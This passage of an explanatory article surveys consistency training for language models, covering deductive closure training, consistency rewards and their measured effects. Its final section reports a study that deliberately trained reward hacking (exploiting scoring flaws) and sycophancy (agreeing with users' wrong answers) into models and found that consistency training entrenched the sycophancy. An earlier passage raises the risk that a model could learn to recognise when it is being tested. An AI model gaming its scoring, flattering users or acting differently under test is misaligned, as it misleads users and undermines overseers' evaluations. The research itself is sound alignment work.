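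Logical mistakes may also do little harm to the belief itself. Someone who has chosen Lisbon for a holiday can give a muddled argument for it and still choose Lisbon afterwards. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and text that looks consistent don't necessarily occur together.

### Training on what follows from a statement

Developers can also try to put the settlement into the weights. An early method came from Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. It works as follows:

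1. The model writes a statement, or the trainers supply one.
2. The model writes other statements that the first one implies or contradicts.
3. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
4. A program finds the most probable way of labelling the statements true or false without a contradiction.
5. The trainers train the model on the result.

Suppose the first statement is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and the model gives it a probability of 60%. It gives 30% to an implication, "The UK is famous for country music", and 90% to a conflicting statement, "Country music originated in the United States". (The probabilities are invented.) Multiplying them gives a score for each labelling:

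| First statement | Implication | Conflicting statement | Score | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 | No |
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 | Yes |
| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 | Yes |

The first row has the highest score, but it contains a contradiction, so the program chooses the third row. The model then trains on the claim that the first statement is false, although it had rated that statement as probably true on its own. The procedure retrieves related beliefs, detects the conflict and decides between them. Training then stores the decision.

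The researchers tested Llama-2-7B on 250 pairs of similar statements of which one is true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States or in Scotland. The figures for "both false" follow from the other results they report:

| Training | Judged both true | Judged both false | Judged both correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| The model's own confident statements only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
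| With contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Training cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both statements, but the version in the second row achieved most of that reduction without comparing any statements. The version with contradictions did best on this measure partly because it rejected both statements twice as often as before. Rejecting both is wrong but consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country.

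In one comparison, training a model on already resolved conflicts worked better than resolving them again for each question. The best trained version scored 85.5% on a fact-checking test, while a version that generated related statements and resolved the conflicts for every question scored 77.7%. But the training used statements generated from the test questions (without their answers), so it was in effect tailored to the test.

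The method also helped with reversed facts. After ordinary training on sentences that named celebrities' parents, the model correctly named the child of a given parent 2.2% of the time. With deductive closure training, it did so 48.3% of the time, although its accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Accuracy on two other kinds of reversed fact rose much less, to 10.7% and 15.7%.

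### Rewarding agreement between answers

The reward that trained DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers to each question separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training should also score answers to related questions together. Their consistency function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. One way to use it is to maximise

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

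where λ determines how much consistency counts. Another is to allow only consistent answers. A third is to find the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's current one and train towards it, and Pres and colleagues treat deductive closure training as roughly one round of this.

Whether two answers are consistent depends on how the questions are related. A question and its negation should get opposite answers, while paraphrases and translations of a question should get the same one. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, give the example of a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in English and Sydney in Swahili, and they train models to give the same answer in both languages.

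One objection is that the model could settle on the wrong answer, Sydney. The earlier model that was 55% accurate and 26% consistent about whether X is larger than Y has an average φ of −0.74. Its φ rises to 0 whether it settles on the truth or the falsehood.

Pres and colleagues would therefore keep the ordinary objective as well. If that objective is accuracy and λ is 1, the model starts with a score of 0.55 − 0.74 = −0.19. Settling on the truth raises the score to 1, but settling on the falsehood also raises it, to 0. Settling on the falsehood lowers the score only when λ is below about 0.74. Forecasts and opinions may have no answer key, so the ordinary objective may do little to favour the truth in those cases.

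A model could also avoid contradiction by never committing itself, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly did with its small reasoning budget, or it could become too rigid to change its answer when the context should change it. Pres and colleagues accept both risks. They also discuss a more speculative one, that a model trained to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested. But they argue that a consistent model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee.

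Their paper is an argument, so the evidence has to come from other work. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that a model's correct answer may change when the context does. Its training method made obscure knowledge about 30% less brittle. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that four kinds of consistency training barely changed accuracy on general tests.

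Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares how far a model's forecast moves when it sees two pieces of evidence at once with how far it should move, given its response to each piece alone. Before training, Qwen3's odds were off by a factor of about 5.7. Training that rewarded good forecasts reduced the discrepancy, although models that forecast better weren't always more consistent.

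### Becoming consistently wrong

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training for agreement reinforces faults. They deliberately trained faults into open-weight models, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These are the shares of runs in which the fault became less common:

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
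|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that spread from narrow training | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training weakens intermittent faults and strengthens stable ones. The models exploited scoring flaws in many ways, but they agreed with users in much the same way every time. One such method trains a model to answer a leading question as it would answer a neutral one. That works if the neutral answer is sound, but these models often flattered the user in their neutral answers too, so the training taught them to flatter more.

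Some of the improvement had little to do with consistency, because training a model on its own answers without comparing or selecting them also reduced the exploitation of scoring flaws in 70% of runs. This training didn't make models more likely to agree with wrong answers, so the comparing and selecting probably caused that harm.

The danger may be smaller for models that have had ordinary post-training. Consistency training raised agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama base models, which had learned only to predict text before the researchers added the fault. In the instruction-tuned versions, agreement fell by an average of 0.2 points. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.
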